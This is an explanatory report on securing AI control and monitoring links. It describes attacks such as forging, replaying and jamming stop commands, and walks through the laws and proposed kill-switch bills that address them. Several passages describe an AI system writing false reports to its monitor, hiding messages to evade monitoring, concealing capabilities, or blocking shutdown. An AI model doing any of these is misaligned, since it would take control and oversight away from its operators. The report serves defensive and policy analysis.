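# Protecting AI monitoring and control channels from tampering and sabotage: laws, technical measures and their deterrent effect

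## Which links connect an AI system to its operators and monitors, and how can they be attacked?

Even a largely autonomous AI system depends on communication links with the people responsible for it. A control channel carries their commands to the system, including the command to stop. A monitoring channel carries logs, sensor data and alerts back to the people or programs that watch it. Someone who interferes with the control channel can keep the system running when its operators want it to stop, or stop it when they want it to run. Interference with the monitoring channel can leave the operators believing that nothing is wrong.

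Tampering means altering, forging or suppressing what a channel carries, or changing the equipment that carries it. Sabotage means damage or disruption meant to stop a channel or system from working, though some statutes define it more narrowly. Governments try to prevent both with criminal penalties and legal duties, while engineers use authentication and physical protection. Almost no one has measured whether these measures deter attacks on AI links, so most of the evidence comes from computer crime, telecommunications, vehicles and aviation.

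### A fleet of delivery vehicles

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 driverless delivery vehicles in one city. An AI system in a remote data centre plans their routes and guides them through traffic. An operator in the company's control room can send a stop command to one vehicle or all of them. A monitoring tool on a separate computer receives the vehicles' data and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

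The company is invented, but fleets of this size exist. At the end of March 2026 the Chinese technology company Baidu had more than 1,000 fully driverless taxis in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Losing a link would disrupt the invented fleet more than Waymo's, because its delivery vehicles receive guidance from the data centre all the time, whereas Waymo's driving software sends questions to human staff only in particular situations.

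### From the stop button to the brakes

Remote operation needs a robot, a communication link and an operator interface. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), a paper on cars with a remote human driver, the link is the radio connection. The delivery fleet's link has more stages.

Suppose vehicle 412 is heading for a closed bridge. The operator presses the stop button in a program on her workstation. The workstation is an endpoint, meaning the device or program at either end of a channel. Her program sends the command by cable to a software interface, the set of requests that the fleet's server accepts from other programs. The command carries a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The server, in the data centre, checks the token and writes a message addressed to vehicle 412. The message travels through a fibre-optic cable and a mobile phone company's network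 to the mast nearest the vehicle, which transmits it by radio to a modem in the vehicle. The vehicle's computer gives the stop command priority over the AI system's latest driving instruction and applies the brakes.

A monitoring report travels the other way. Sensors in the vehicle measure speed, position and brake pressure, and its computer packs the readings into a message. This goes by radio to the mast and then by cable to the data centre, where a second software interface passes a copy to the monitoring tool. The operator cannot see vehicle 412 from her desk, so she knows it has stopped only because a report shows a speed of zero.

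The monitoring and control channels have different purposes and different endpoints on the company's side, but they share a modem, a mast, a cable and a building. Similarly, on American freight trains, a device on the last car sends status data to the locomotive by radio and can receive brake commands in return, according to SecurityWeek. When a fault cuts a shared link, the operator can neither stop the machine nor monitor it.

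A software agent, such as one that processes insurance claims, has the same links, except that none of them use radio. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a language model inside a harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as input. The harness may also contain checkpoints where someone has to approve an action. It is the natural place to send a stop command and to collect logs, both of which travel through software interfaces, cables and data centres. Since there is no radio signal to jam, the security of these links depends on who or what can change the harness.

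### Seven attacks

A secure channel should have three properties. Authentication is proof that a message comes from its stated sender. Integrity means that nobody has changed the message since it left the sender. Availability means that the channel works when someone needs it.

| Attack | An instance from the fleet | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A listener follows the vehicles' movements | None of the three; it breaks confidentiality |
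| Forging | An outsider sends a stop command to every vehicle | Authentication |
| Altering | A stop command for vehicle 412 arrives as one for vehicle 421 | Integrity |
| Replaying | Last night's report of a parked vehicle arrives while it is moving | Authentication |
| Blocking | The stop command never reaches the vehicle | Availability |
| Taking over an endpoint | An intruder uses the operator's own workstation | Authentication first, then potentially the other two |
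| Cutting a cable | The data centre loses contact with the whole fleet | Availability |

**Reading** messages does little immediate harm to the fleet, but it helps an attacker prepare other attacks by showing what genuine messages look like. Anyone in range with a suitable receiver can pick up a radio signal, and only encryption hides its content. Cables are harder to listen to, but still vulnerable. *SoK*, a survey by Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh that draws on 1,899 studies of the security of unmanned vehicles, describes taps that bend an optical fibre so that some of the light escapes, with minimal disruption to the service.

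**Forging** works in both directions. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, and its *Unauthorized Message* (2026) divides forged messages to industrial equipment into command messages and reporting messages, which correspond closely to the control and monitoring channels here. MITRE records that attackers in Dallas sent commands that set off tornado sirens across the city when there was no tornado. At Maroochy in Australia, the attacker on the water system used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions, some of them to the central computer. A forged report can show that all is normal, or it can invent a fault somewhere else, which MITRE lists as a way to draw operators away from the real problem.

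An attacker may need little to forge a command, as the freight-train link shows. In *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could create false brake commands with a software-defined radio, which uses a computer program to generate its signals. The protocol relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message to reveal transmission errors. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate it, so it doesn't verify the sender. A forged command could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no actual attack and rated the flaw as not exploitable remotely; the attacker has to be within range of the radio link. The delivery fleet would have the same weakness if its vehicles obeyed any correctly formatted stop command without cryptographically checking its origin.

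To alter a message in transit, an attacker needs a position between the two endpoints. On a mobile network, a false base station can provide one. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh report that such stations can lure vehicles into connecting and can force a connection into a mode without encryption or integrity checks. They also point out that routes and geofences (boundaries a vehicle must not cross) are loaded before the vehicle leaves the depot, over maintenance connections that staff tend to trust. An attacker who edits a route at that stage changes the vehicle's instructions without needing access to the radio link.

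**Replaying** means recording a genuine message and sending it again later. For example, an attacker could resend last week's stop command to halt vehicle 412 in a tunnel. Replay is awkward to classify because the operator did write the message and nobody has altered it. It is best classed as a failure of authentication, since whoever is sending the message now is not the party named in it. Encryption alone does not prevent replay, because an attacker can record and resend a message without being able to read it.

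An attacker can **block** a radio signal by jamming it with enough interference that the receiver cannot pick it out. MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026) covers software attacks that block messages by changing a device at one end or intercepting traffic in the middle. During the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, the hacking group Sandworm put malicious firmware on the converters that connected serial equipment to the network. The converters stopped working, which according to MITRE blocked both commands to the equipment and reports from it. Blocking reports can hide what an attacker is doing, but blocking commands can be worse because it prevents operators from correcting a condition they already know is unsafe.

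Too many messages can also overwhelm a channel. On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across roughly a third of the city. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some asked human staff for confirmation first, and the Cyprus Mail quotes the company as saying that the surge of requests delayed replies and added to congestion. No attack caused this surge, but an attacker who flooded the delivery fleet's server with requests could plausibly cause the same delay.

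How much an attacker gains by blocking the link depends on what the delivery vehicles do when they lose it. If they keep driving, a jammer can prevent operators from stopping them remotely. A fail-safe design avoids this by moving to a safe state, such as stopping, when it loses the link, but this also lets an attacker stop the vehicles by jamming it.

Something like the second outcome happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when many of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis halted in traffic. Police began to receive calls at around 8:57 p.m. and gave system failure as the preliminary explanation, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* put the number of vehicles at 100 or more. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published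 a hundred days later by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gave 80 to 100 and said that the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. That explanation is credible but not settled. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, in *Около 200 автономни таксита блокираха внезапно в Китай*, counted about 200 vehicles and noted that Baidu had not fully explained why they all lost their connection together. None of these accounts mentions an attack. By the next day Baidu had suspended its service across Wuhan, and 凤凰网科技 reported in July that most of the taxis there were still parked.

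Police reported no injuries, but the commentary describes several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. This supports the argument in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that immediate braking is a simple but unsafe fallback. A Chinese draft national standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated vehicles to rely on their on-board systems when the connection is poor. Attackers would then gain less from blocking the connection, provided the on-board system can find a suitable place to stop.

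A backup link also helps, but attackers can exploit it. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe attackers who jam a vehicle's mobile connection to push it onto a satellite link and then degrade that link as well. If the backup has weaker authentication than the main link, attackers have a reason to jam the main link.

**Taking over an endpoint** bypasses protections on the link. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine, Sandworm gained control of operators' workstations and used them to send commands to the grid's substations. Nothing obvious marked the commands as illegitimate, since they came from the right machines. An intruder on the delivery company's workstation could likewise stop the fleet or set the monitoring tool to ignore an alarm. Stealing the token for the software interface may be enough, and so may stealing a vehicle. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh note that a captured machine can yield the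 keys and passwords it used to communicate, which its captor can then use to impersonate it.

**Cutting a cable** needs the least knowledge. Optical fibre is immune to radio jamming, but it can be cut with a spade. Jamming affects only vehicles within range of the transmitter, whereas if the delivery company's data centre has one cable to the outside world, a single cut disconnects all 1,000 vehicles from the AI system, the operator and the monitoring tool.

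### Who might attack

The possible attackers differ in what they want and what access they start with. Criminals could threaten to halt the fleet unless the company pays, or falsify one vehicle's position while they empty it. Activists who object to driverless vehicles might prefer a highly visible stoppage. An insider, such as an operator with a grievance, already has a workstation and a valid token, so does not need to forge anything. Governments can spend a long time preparing and may want disruption for its own sake. The United States and its allies attribute Sandworm to Russian military intelligence.

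The AI system belongs on the list because it sits at one end of both channels. It could defeat the monitoring channel without a break-in by writing false reports, and it could defeat the control channel the same way if the stop command passed through software it could modify. Reid and colleagues say the failures that motivate AI safety research include agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking communication. They also caution that words such as "planning" and "colluding" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent. The word "attacker" does not imply such intent here either. A suppressed stop command is equally dangerous for the operator of vehicle 412 whether or not it was intended.

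### Deterrence and displacement

Deterrence by punishment discourages attacks by threatening a penalty. Someone with a jammer leaves a delivery fleet alone because he expects the police to find him and a court to send him to prison. The threat works only on people who know about it, believe it and care about the penalty.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. If vehicles reject every stop command that lacks a valid authentication code, an attacker who knows this may decide not to send a forged command. If the attacker tries anyway and fails, the defence has worked but has not deterred the attempt.

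Displacement is a shift of attacks to another target, place, time, method or attacker after one target gains protection. An attacker who gives up forging radio commands to one company's vehicles may instead cut the cable to its data centre, or forge commands to a rival's vehicles that still accept unauthenticated ones. In both cases the first company's records would show forgeries falling to zero, so a study of displacement must also count other kinds of attack and attacks on other targets.

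## Which existing crimes cover interference with these links?

The threat of punishment can deter an attack on the delivery fleet only if the attack is a crime. Most such attacks are crimes, but under laws written for other purposes. Computer-crime laws protect the machines at each end of a link and the data that passes between them. Communications laws protect the line or the radio signal. Britain's sabotage law protects almost anything, but only against people connected to a foreign power. Cutting a cable can therefore be a minor offence or carry a life sentence, depending on which law applies.

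### Interfering with computers

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually known as the Budapest Convention, is the closest thing to an international standard. Each country that joins promises to create certain offences in its own law. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 countries that had joined by 2 June 2026. The convention defines a computer system as any device, or group of connected devices, that runs a program to process data automatically. This covers the operator's workstation, the server, the monitoring tool, vehicle 412 and the machine that runs a software agent's harness.

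The United Nations adopted a newer treaty in December 2024, but it is not yet in force. The European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces its text. The five offences that matter most for communication links are almost the same in both treaties.

| Offence | Article (Budapest / UN) | Conduct | How a country may narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | 2 / 7 | Entering all or part of a computer system | Require a breach of security measures, a dishonest intent or a connection to another system |
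| Illegal interception | 3 / 8 | Capturing private transmissions by technical means | Require a dishonest intent or a connection to another system |
| Data interference | 4 / 9 | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Require serious harm |
| System interference | 5 / 10 | Seriously hindering a system by sending data to it, or by damaging, altering or suppressing data | No option in the article |
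| Misuse of devices | 6 / 11 | Making, supplying or possessing attack tools or passwords | Drop most of it, except the supply of passwords and access codes |

All five offences require the offender to act intentionally and "without right", which roughly means without permission or legal authority. An engineer who accidentally disconnects the fleet commits none of them, however careless she was. For misuse of devices, the offender must also intend the tool or password to be used to commit one of the other four. Both treaties exempt authorised testing, so the delivery company can hire someone to build a transmitter that forges stop commands and test it on the company's own vehicles.

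The offence of system interference fits a forged stop command well, because the attacker transmits data that hinders the vehicle's functioning by stopping it in the road. It also fits a replayed command, since the message can be either a forgery or a recording of a genuine one. It is harder to tell whether the hindrance is serious, a word that neither treaty defines. Halting 1,000 vehicles in the rush hour surely qualifies, but halting one for ten seconds may not.

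False reports fit the wording of these offences less well than forged commands do, although they could be more dangerous. Suppose an attacker sends the monitoring tool an extra message saying that vehicle 412 is parked when it is moving. He has not altered or deleted any existing data, so data interference does not clearly apply. The tool keeps running, so a defence lawyer could argue that nobody has hindered it. The Budapest Convention also has an offence of computer-related forgery, which covers the input of false data, but only if the forger intends someone to rely on it "for legal purposes". A prosecutor could reasonably reply that a monitoring tool that shows the wrong position is not functioning. The attacker may also have broken into something to send the message, which is illegal access. If he suppressed the genuine report as well, data interference applies directly.

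System interference covers only methods that involve data, so it may not cover physical attacks such as cutting a cable with a spade or jamming a link with radio noise. A prosecutor could argue that both suppress data by preventing it from arriving. This argument is easier to make in the European Union, because Article 4 of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) also covers interrupting a system and making data inaccessible.

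The Budapest Convention requires sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and that include imprisonment, but it does not specify the length of sentences. The European Union's directive requires each member state to set a maximum sentence of at least two years for cases that are not minor. The maximum must be at least three years for attacks that affect a significant number of systems, typically through networks of hijacked computers. It must be at least five years when a criminal organisation interferes with systems or data, when the interference causes serious damage, or when the target is a critical infrastructure system. The directive does not require judges to impose any particular sentence.

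The delivery fleet probably would not qualify as critical infrastructure under the five-year rule. In its recitals, the European Union describes critical infrastructure as something essential to vital functions of society and includes power plants and transport networks among the examples. A parcel service does not easily fit that description, but the mobile network that carries the stop command fits it better. An attack on the network could therefore expose the offender to a heavier sentence than an attack on the vehicles, even if the vehicles were his real target.

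Britain prosecutes most interference with these links under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the United States does so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Britain also has road-traffic offences of tampering with vehicles, but these best fit physical interference. Halting a vehicle from a laptop seems closer to a computer offence.

### Cutting lines and jamming radio

Section 1362 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Communication lines, stations or systems*, describes attacks on a communication link almost perfectly. It punishes anyone who wilfully or maliciously damages a communications system, interferes with its working, or obstructs or delays a message, as well as anyone who attempts or conspires to do so. It would cover cutting a cable, jamming a signal, or using a malicious program to hold back a stop command. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according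 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Destruction Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors.

Section 1362 protects only systems that the federal government operates or controls and private systems that serve, or are meant to serve, military or civil defence functions. The delivery company's own cable serves neither function, so it isn't covered. If the company rents space on a cable that also carries military traffic, that cable may qualify, even if the attacker doesn't know about the traffic. In its guide for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice advises them to argue that such ignorance is no defence because the military connection only determines whether the case belongs in federal court. The department supports this argument by analogy with other cases, so it is better read as the government's position than as settled law.

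The *Stopping the Theft and Destruction of Broadband Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in April 2025, would delete the military and civil defence condition and extend section 1362 to systems operated by "any other person or entity". It would also name broadband facilities, defining broadband as a mass-market retail service. A company's private link may not meet that definition, but the general wording appears broad enough to cover it anyway. Because section 1362 already applies to radio systems and to interference without physical damage, the change would reach beyond cable theft and make jamming the delivery fleet a federal offence punishable by up to ten years in prison.

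Congress had not made that change by the summer of 2026. *H.R. 2784 (119th) Bill Overview*, from the legislation tracker PolicySoup, showed the bill still with the House Judiciary Committee in June, and the U.S. Code still contained the old condition on 22 July.

For most private lines, then, the penalty depends heavily on the state. Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Experts Urge Congress to Act Against Copper Theft* reports that Olivia Trusty, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, told an industry event that 28 states treat vandalism of infrastructure or copper theft as a felony, the more serious class of American crime, and 22 do not. She argued that this gives offenders an opportunity in the states with weaker penalties. If offenders do choose states this way, crime is being displaced to those states.

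Many people who cut communication lines have no interest in what the lines carry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, counts nearly 6,000 incidents of theft and vandalism against communications infrastructure in 2024. Its *Congress and States Should Close Loopholes to Stop Broadband Vandals* (2025) explains that thieves often want copper to sell and frequently cut fibre by mistake. A thief who cuts the delivery company's line disconnects 1,000 vehicles without intending to hinder any computer, so system interference is a poor charge. An offence that protects the line itself fits better, because the thief did mean to cut the cable.

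Separate laws cover interference with radio signals. In the United States, section 333 of Title 47 covers radio communications and section 1367 of Title 18 covers satellite transmissions. Britain has the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. Laws of this kind make it an offence to interfere with the signal itself, so a prosecutor doesn't have to argue that radio noise is a form of computer data.

### Sabotage for a foreign power

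Section 12 of Britain's National Security Act 2023, headed *Sabotage*, avoids almost all of these definitional difficulties. It applies when a person's conduct damages an asset, which can be anything, including an electronic system or information. "Damage" includes alteration, interference and any loss of availability or reliability, even a temporary one. Jamming a control channel makes it unavailable, and sending false reports to a monitoring tool makes it less reliable, so both count as damage even though nothing is broken.

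The mental element is also wider than in the treaties, because recklessness about the damage is enough, whereas the treaty offences require intention. Someone who tests a jammer beside the depot, aware that the fleet might stop, could be reckless even if he hoped it would not.

The offence has two further conditions. The person must have a purpose that they know, or have reason to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and the conduct must be linked to a foreign power. According to the British government factsheet *Sabotage* (2024), the link can be direct instructions or funding from a foreign state, or an intention to benefit one. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, must approve any prosecution. Section 12 does not cover an extortionist who halts the delivery fleet for money, or an activist who halts it in protest against driverless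 vehicles, unless a foreign power is involved. Even then, a prosecutor would have to explain how delaying parcels harms the national interest, which would be easier if the stalled vehicles also blocked ambulances.

The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, which the government expects courts to use only in the most serious cases, such as those involving deaths or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The *Sabotage* factsheet describes this maximum as in line with those of the Computer Misuse Act and the Criminal Damage Act 1971, so the new offence did not raise the highest penalty a saboteur could face. It did give prosecutors a single charge for physical and electronic attacks, with a broad definition of damage.

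Two of the factsheet's hypothetical cases resemble attacks on AI links. In one, a person acting for a foreign power infects a water treatment plant with malware that changes how the safety functions operate and shuts the site down. In the other, a contractor at a nuclear energy company follows a foreign power's instructions to skip compulsory safety procedures. The contractor has legitimate access and commits the offence by failing to act, as a fleet technician might by not reconnecting an alarm. The government also has in mind "pre-positioning", which means installing malware for later use. It links section 12 to a separate offence of preparatory conduct so that the police can step in before the malware does harm.

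### The seven attacks compared

The table applies these laws to the attacks on the delivery fleet. It lists forged commands separately from forged reports, and jamming separately from blocking by software. It covers only attackers who act intentionally and without permission. The entries are based on the wording of the statutes, which a court might interpret differently.

| Attack | Budapest Convention offences | US section 1362, if the line qualifies | UK section 12, if its purpose and foreign power conditions are met |
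|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Illegal interception | Doubtful if the link keeps working normally | Doubtful, since nothing is damaged |
| Forging a stop command | System interference, if serious | Probably | Yes |
| Forging a report | Uncertain without a break-in or the loss of a genuine report | Probably | Yes |
| Altering a message | Data interference | Probably | Yes |
| Replaying a message | As for a forged command or report | Probably | Yes |
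| Blocking by software | Data interference; system interference, if serious | Yes | Yes |
| Jamming | Arguable; radio laws fit better | Yes | Yes |
| Taking over an endpoint | Illegal access, then whichever offence the intruder commits next | Yes, if it disrupts the link | Yes, once the intruder changes or disrupts anything |
| Cutting a cable | Arguable; laws on property and communication lines fit better | Yes | Yes |

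An outsider who attacks the fleet will usually commit at least one of these offences, but national versions can be narrower than the table suggests. When Azerbaijan signed the UN convention in October 2025, it entered reservations that limit illegal access to people who breach security measures with a dishonest or criminal purpose, and data interference to cases of serious harm. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces these reservations on its page *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Overheid.nl). Under a rule like this, a company that leaves its control channel unprotected may lose legal protection, because an intruder has no security measure to breach. The American freight-train link described earlier could raise this problem, because it does not verify who sent a brake command.

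### An owner who disables its own monitor

Suppose the delivery company finds that its monitoring tool raises too many alarms and slows down deliveries, so a manager turns it off. The vehicles are then as poorly supervised as they would be after a successful attack. But none of the five treaty offences applies, because the tool, the server and the data belong to the company, which has the right to change them. The Council of Europe's convention makes companies liable for crimes that their senior staff commit for the company's benefit, but only if there is a crime. The offences also don't apply to an AI developer that removes the approval checkpoints from its own agent's harness.

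Whether tampering is a crime can depend on who owns the monitor. If an insurer has installed its own monitoring device in each vehicle, the delivery company may have no right to disable it. If the company edits its own logs before giving them to a regulator, the forgery offence may apply, since the regulator will rely on the logs for a legal purpose. Section 12 contains no exception for a person's own property, so it could cover a company that disables its own monitor for a foreign power. It does not cover a manager who does so only to speed up deliveries. To make that a crime, legislators would have to impose a duty to keep the monitor running, since a ban on breaking into other people's systems does not apply to him.

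### An employee with authorised access

An operator with a grievance has a workstation, a valid token and permission to use both, so illegal access is difficult to prove. Under a rule like Azerbaijan's it is probably impossible, since she has not breached any security measure. Data interference and system interference are more promising charges because they depend on whether she had the right to carry out the particular act. Her permission to open the fleet program didn't cover deleting a week of logs or stranding 1,000 vehicles out of spite.

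Proof then depends on how clearly the company defined her authority. If her job includes stopping the fleet in an emergency, she can claim she saw one. That claim would be harder to sustain if a written rule required a second person's approval for a full stop, and prosecutors could point to the rule as a clear limit she exceeded.

Omissions are even harder to fit under existing crimes. An operator who sees an alarm and tells nobody has arguably suppressed it, but the treaties refer to suppressing data, and the data is still on her screen. British sabotage law covers such an omission only if its other conditions are met, including the link to a foreign power. If an AI system withholds the alarm and no human told it to, there may be nobody who acted intentionally.

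### An offender abroad

Someone in another country can forge commands through the fleet's software interface without coming near a vehicle. Section 12 expressly applies wherever the person or the asset is. Most of the work is in obtaining the evidence and the suspect, and the Budapest Convention is most useful for this. One party can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for the data. Parties can extradite suspects if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison in both countries. A country that refuses extradition only because the suspect is its own citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if asked.

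A government that supports the attacker has ways to avoid helping investigators. The Council of Europe's convention allows a country to refuse a preservation request if it considers the offence political or thinks that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Countries that have never joined the convention, including Russia and China, have no obligations under it.

Both have signed the UN convention, which could eventually fill part of this gap. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, it is open for signature until the end of 2026 and will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 95 signatories, including the European Union and the United Kingdom, but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States was not listed. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the State Department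 told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty. Even ratification will not guarantee extradition. Vietnam, for example, will use the convention as a legal basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

Some governments already want to add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal for an offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI and a Russian one for an offence covering the criminal use of AI. As described there, both concern what people do with AI, not interference with an AI system's links. Anjum and Abdalla object that the convention's wording is technology-neutral, so it can already apply to crimes that involve AI. Britain wants new offences only where the convention is insufficient and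 other international agreements leave a real gap. An offence of forging commands to an AI system would probably fail the first condition, because the convention's offence of system interference already covers the serious cases.

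## What have lawmakers proposed for AI shutdown and monitoring links?

The manager who turned off the delivery company's monitoring tool committed no crime, because the company owned the tool. Legislators who wanted to change that could require the company to keep the link working and secure, and penalise it for letting the link fail, or they could make it an offence for anyone, including the owner, to interfere with the link. Only the offence would punish an attacker, but it would not make anyone build a stop command that works. The duty on the company would help even if the police never found the attacker.

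Most AI-specific proposals so far would create legal duties. The two most detailed are an American bill about large AI systems and a British amendment about data centres. Neither was law in late November 2026, and neither would make it a crime for an outsider to block a shutdown command. The "Autonomous Systems Tampering Act" is a privately written text with no legislative standing.

### The American bill

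Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsors' print of 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for certain AI companies. The rules would require each company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the system from running (the bill's term is "inference", the process by which a trained model produces output)
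- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could revise these definitions every year.

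The delivery company would probably fall outside the bill because it uses AI to run its own vehicles and does not sell access to it. But it might rent its route-planning model from a developer the bill covers. If the department ordered that developer to shut the model down, 1,000 vehicles would lose their guidance, and the developer would have to warn the company only "to the extent practicable". The vehicles would still need their own fail-safe design.

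As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, a company would carry out an order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the action ordered would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

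The company would have to confirm that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and its telemetry, the operating data that the system sends back. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Telemetry comes from the company's own monitoring channel, which someone may have tampered with, so an on-site inspector has a better chance of noticing that the system is still running.

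The penalties are civil, so nobody would go to prison. A company could pay up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue from the system, the higher maximum is more than 14 times the system's daily revenue, and few companies could treat that as a normal business cost.

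A company can avoid the lower penalty for a technical defect, which does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. For example, a company could discover that its shutdown command no longer reached the system, take four weeks to repair it and owe nothing. That seems generous for a safeguard that may be needed within minutes, though it does give engineers a reason to look for faults and fix them.

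The bill also does not specify how the department should send an order to the company, or how the company should check that the order is genuine. An attacker who convincingly impersonated the department might persuade a company to shut down its own system.

### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
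- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitoring mechanism.

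The first item does not specify who commits the sabotage, so a blocked shutdown instruction counts whether the cause is a jammer, an employee or the AI system. In each case, the bill requires the company to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the company may receive an emergency order. An outside saboteur would face only existing criminal law. A saboteur who wanted the system out of service might even benefit, because the interference would give the department grounds to order a shutdown.

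Concealment, however, counts only when the AI system does it, so the list does not include a manager switching off a monitoring tool. The bill also would not require companies to monitor their systems. Since the 15 days begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful competitor. The department would therefore learn least about poorly monitored systems, which it most needs to know about.

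Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count as covered incidents. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, because without it a developer that tests whether a model resists shutdown would have to report every test in which the model resisted.

But the exclusion may also remove the case that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that a test no longer qualifies once the system has left that environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", which might still cover the test. A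 stronger objection to applying the bill is that OpenAI had not released the model, because the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to third parties.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

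### A secure line from ministers to data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's security rules for essential services. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), better known as NC12, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running there. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

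A minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a relevant computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

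NC12 deals with the communication link much more directly than the American bill. The regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply, provide secure communication channels for the minister's use, and hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive an order safely and carry it out. The exercises are valuable because a link that goes unused for years can fail unnoticed. Someone may change a telephone number, let a digital certificate expire or leave the company without handing over the procedure.

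The amendment does not define "secure", so the regulations would have to. Above all, the channel would need authentication, because a forged order could close a data centre. If that data centre guided the delivery fleet, one forged order would have the same effect as 1,000 forged stop commands to the vehicles. The channel would also need to remain available in an emergency, since one severe enough to justify an order might also disrupt the telephone and computer networks that normally carry it.

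NC12 would also make it an offence for data centre operators to fail to comply with its requirements. An operator that never installed the secure channel, or skipped the exercises, could face prosecution. The offence would not cover someone who cut the channel from outside, because the requirements apply only to operators. It may not cover an operator that ignores a shutdown order either, since ministers would give the order under one subsection and the offence refers to requirements made under another. The regulations could close that gap. They could also let ministers close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, and give the operator a right to apply to the High Court.

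Other MPs worried about shutdown links that foreign suppliers might control. In the debate of 16 June 2026, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, proposed a review of foreign state ownership among makers of cellular modules, the parts that connect machines to mobile networks, such as the modem in vehicle 412. She said a minister she had met saw no need for action.

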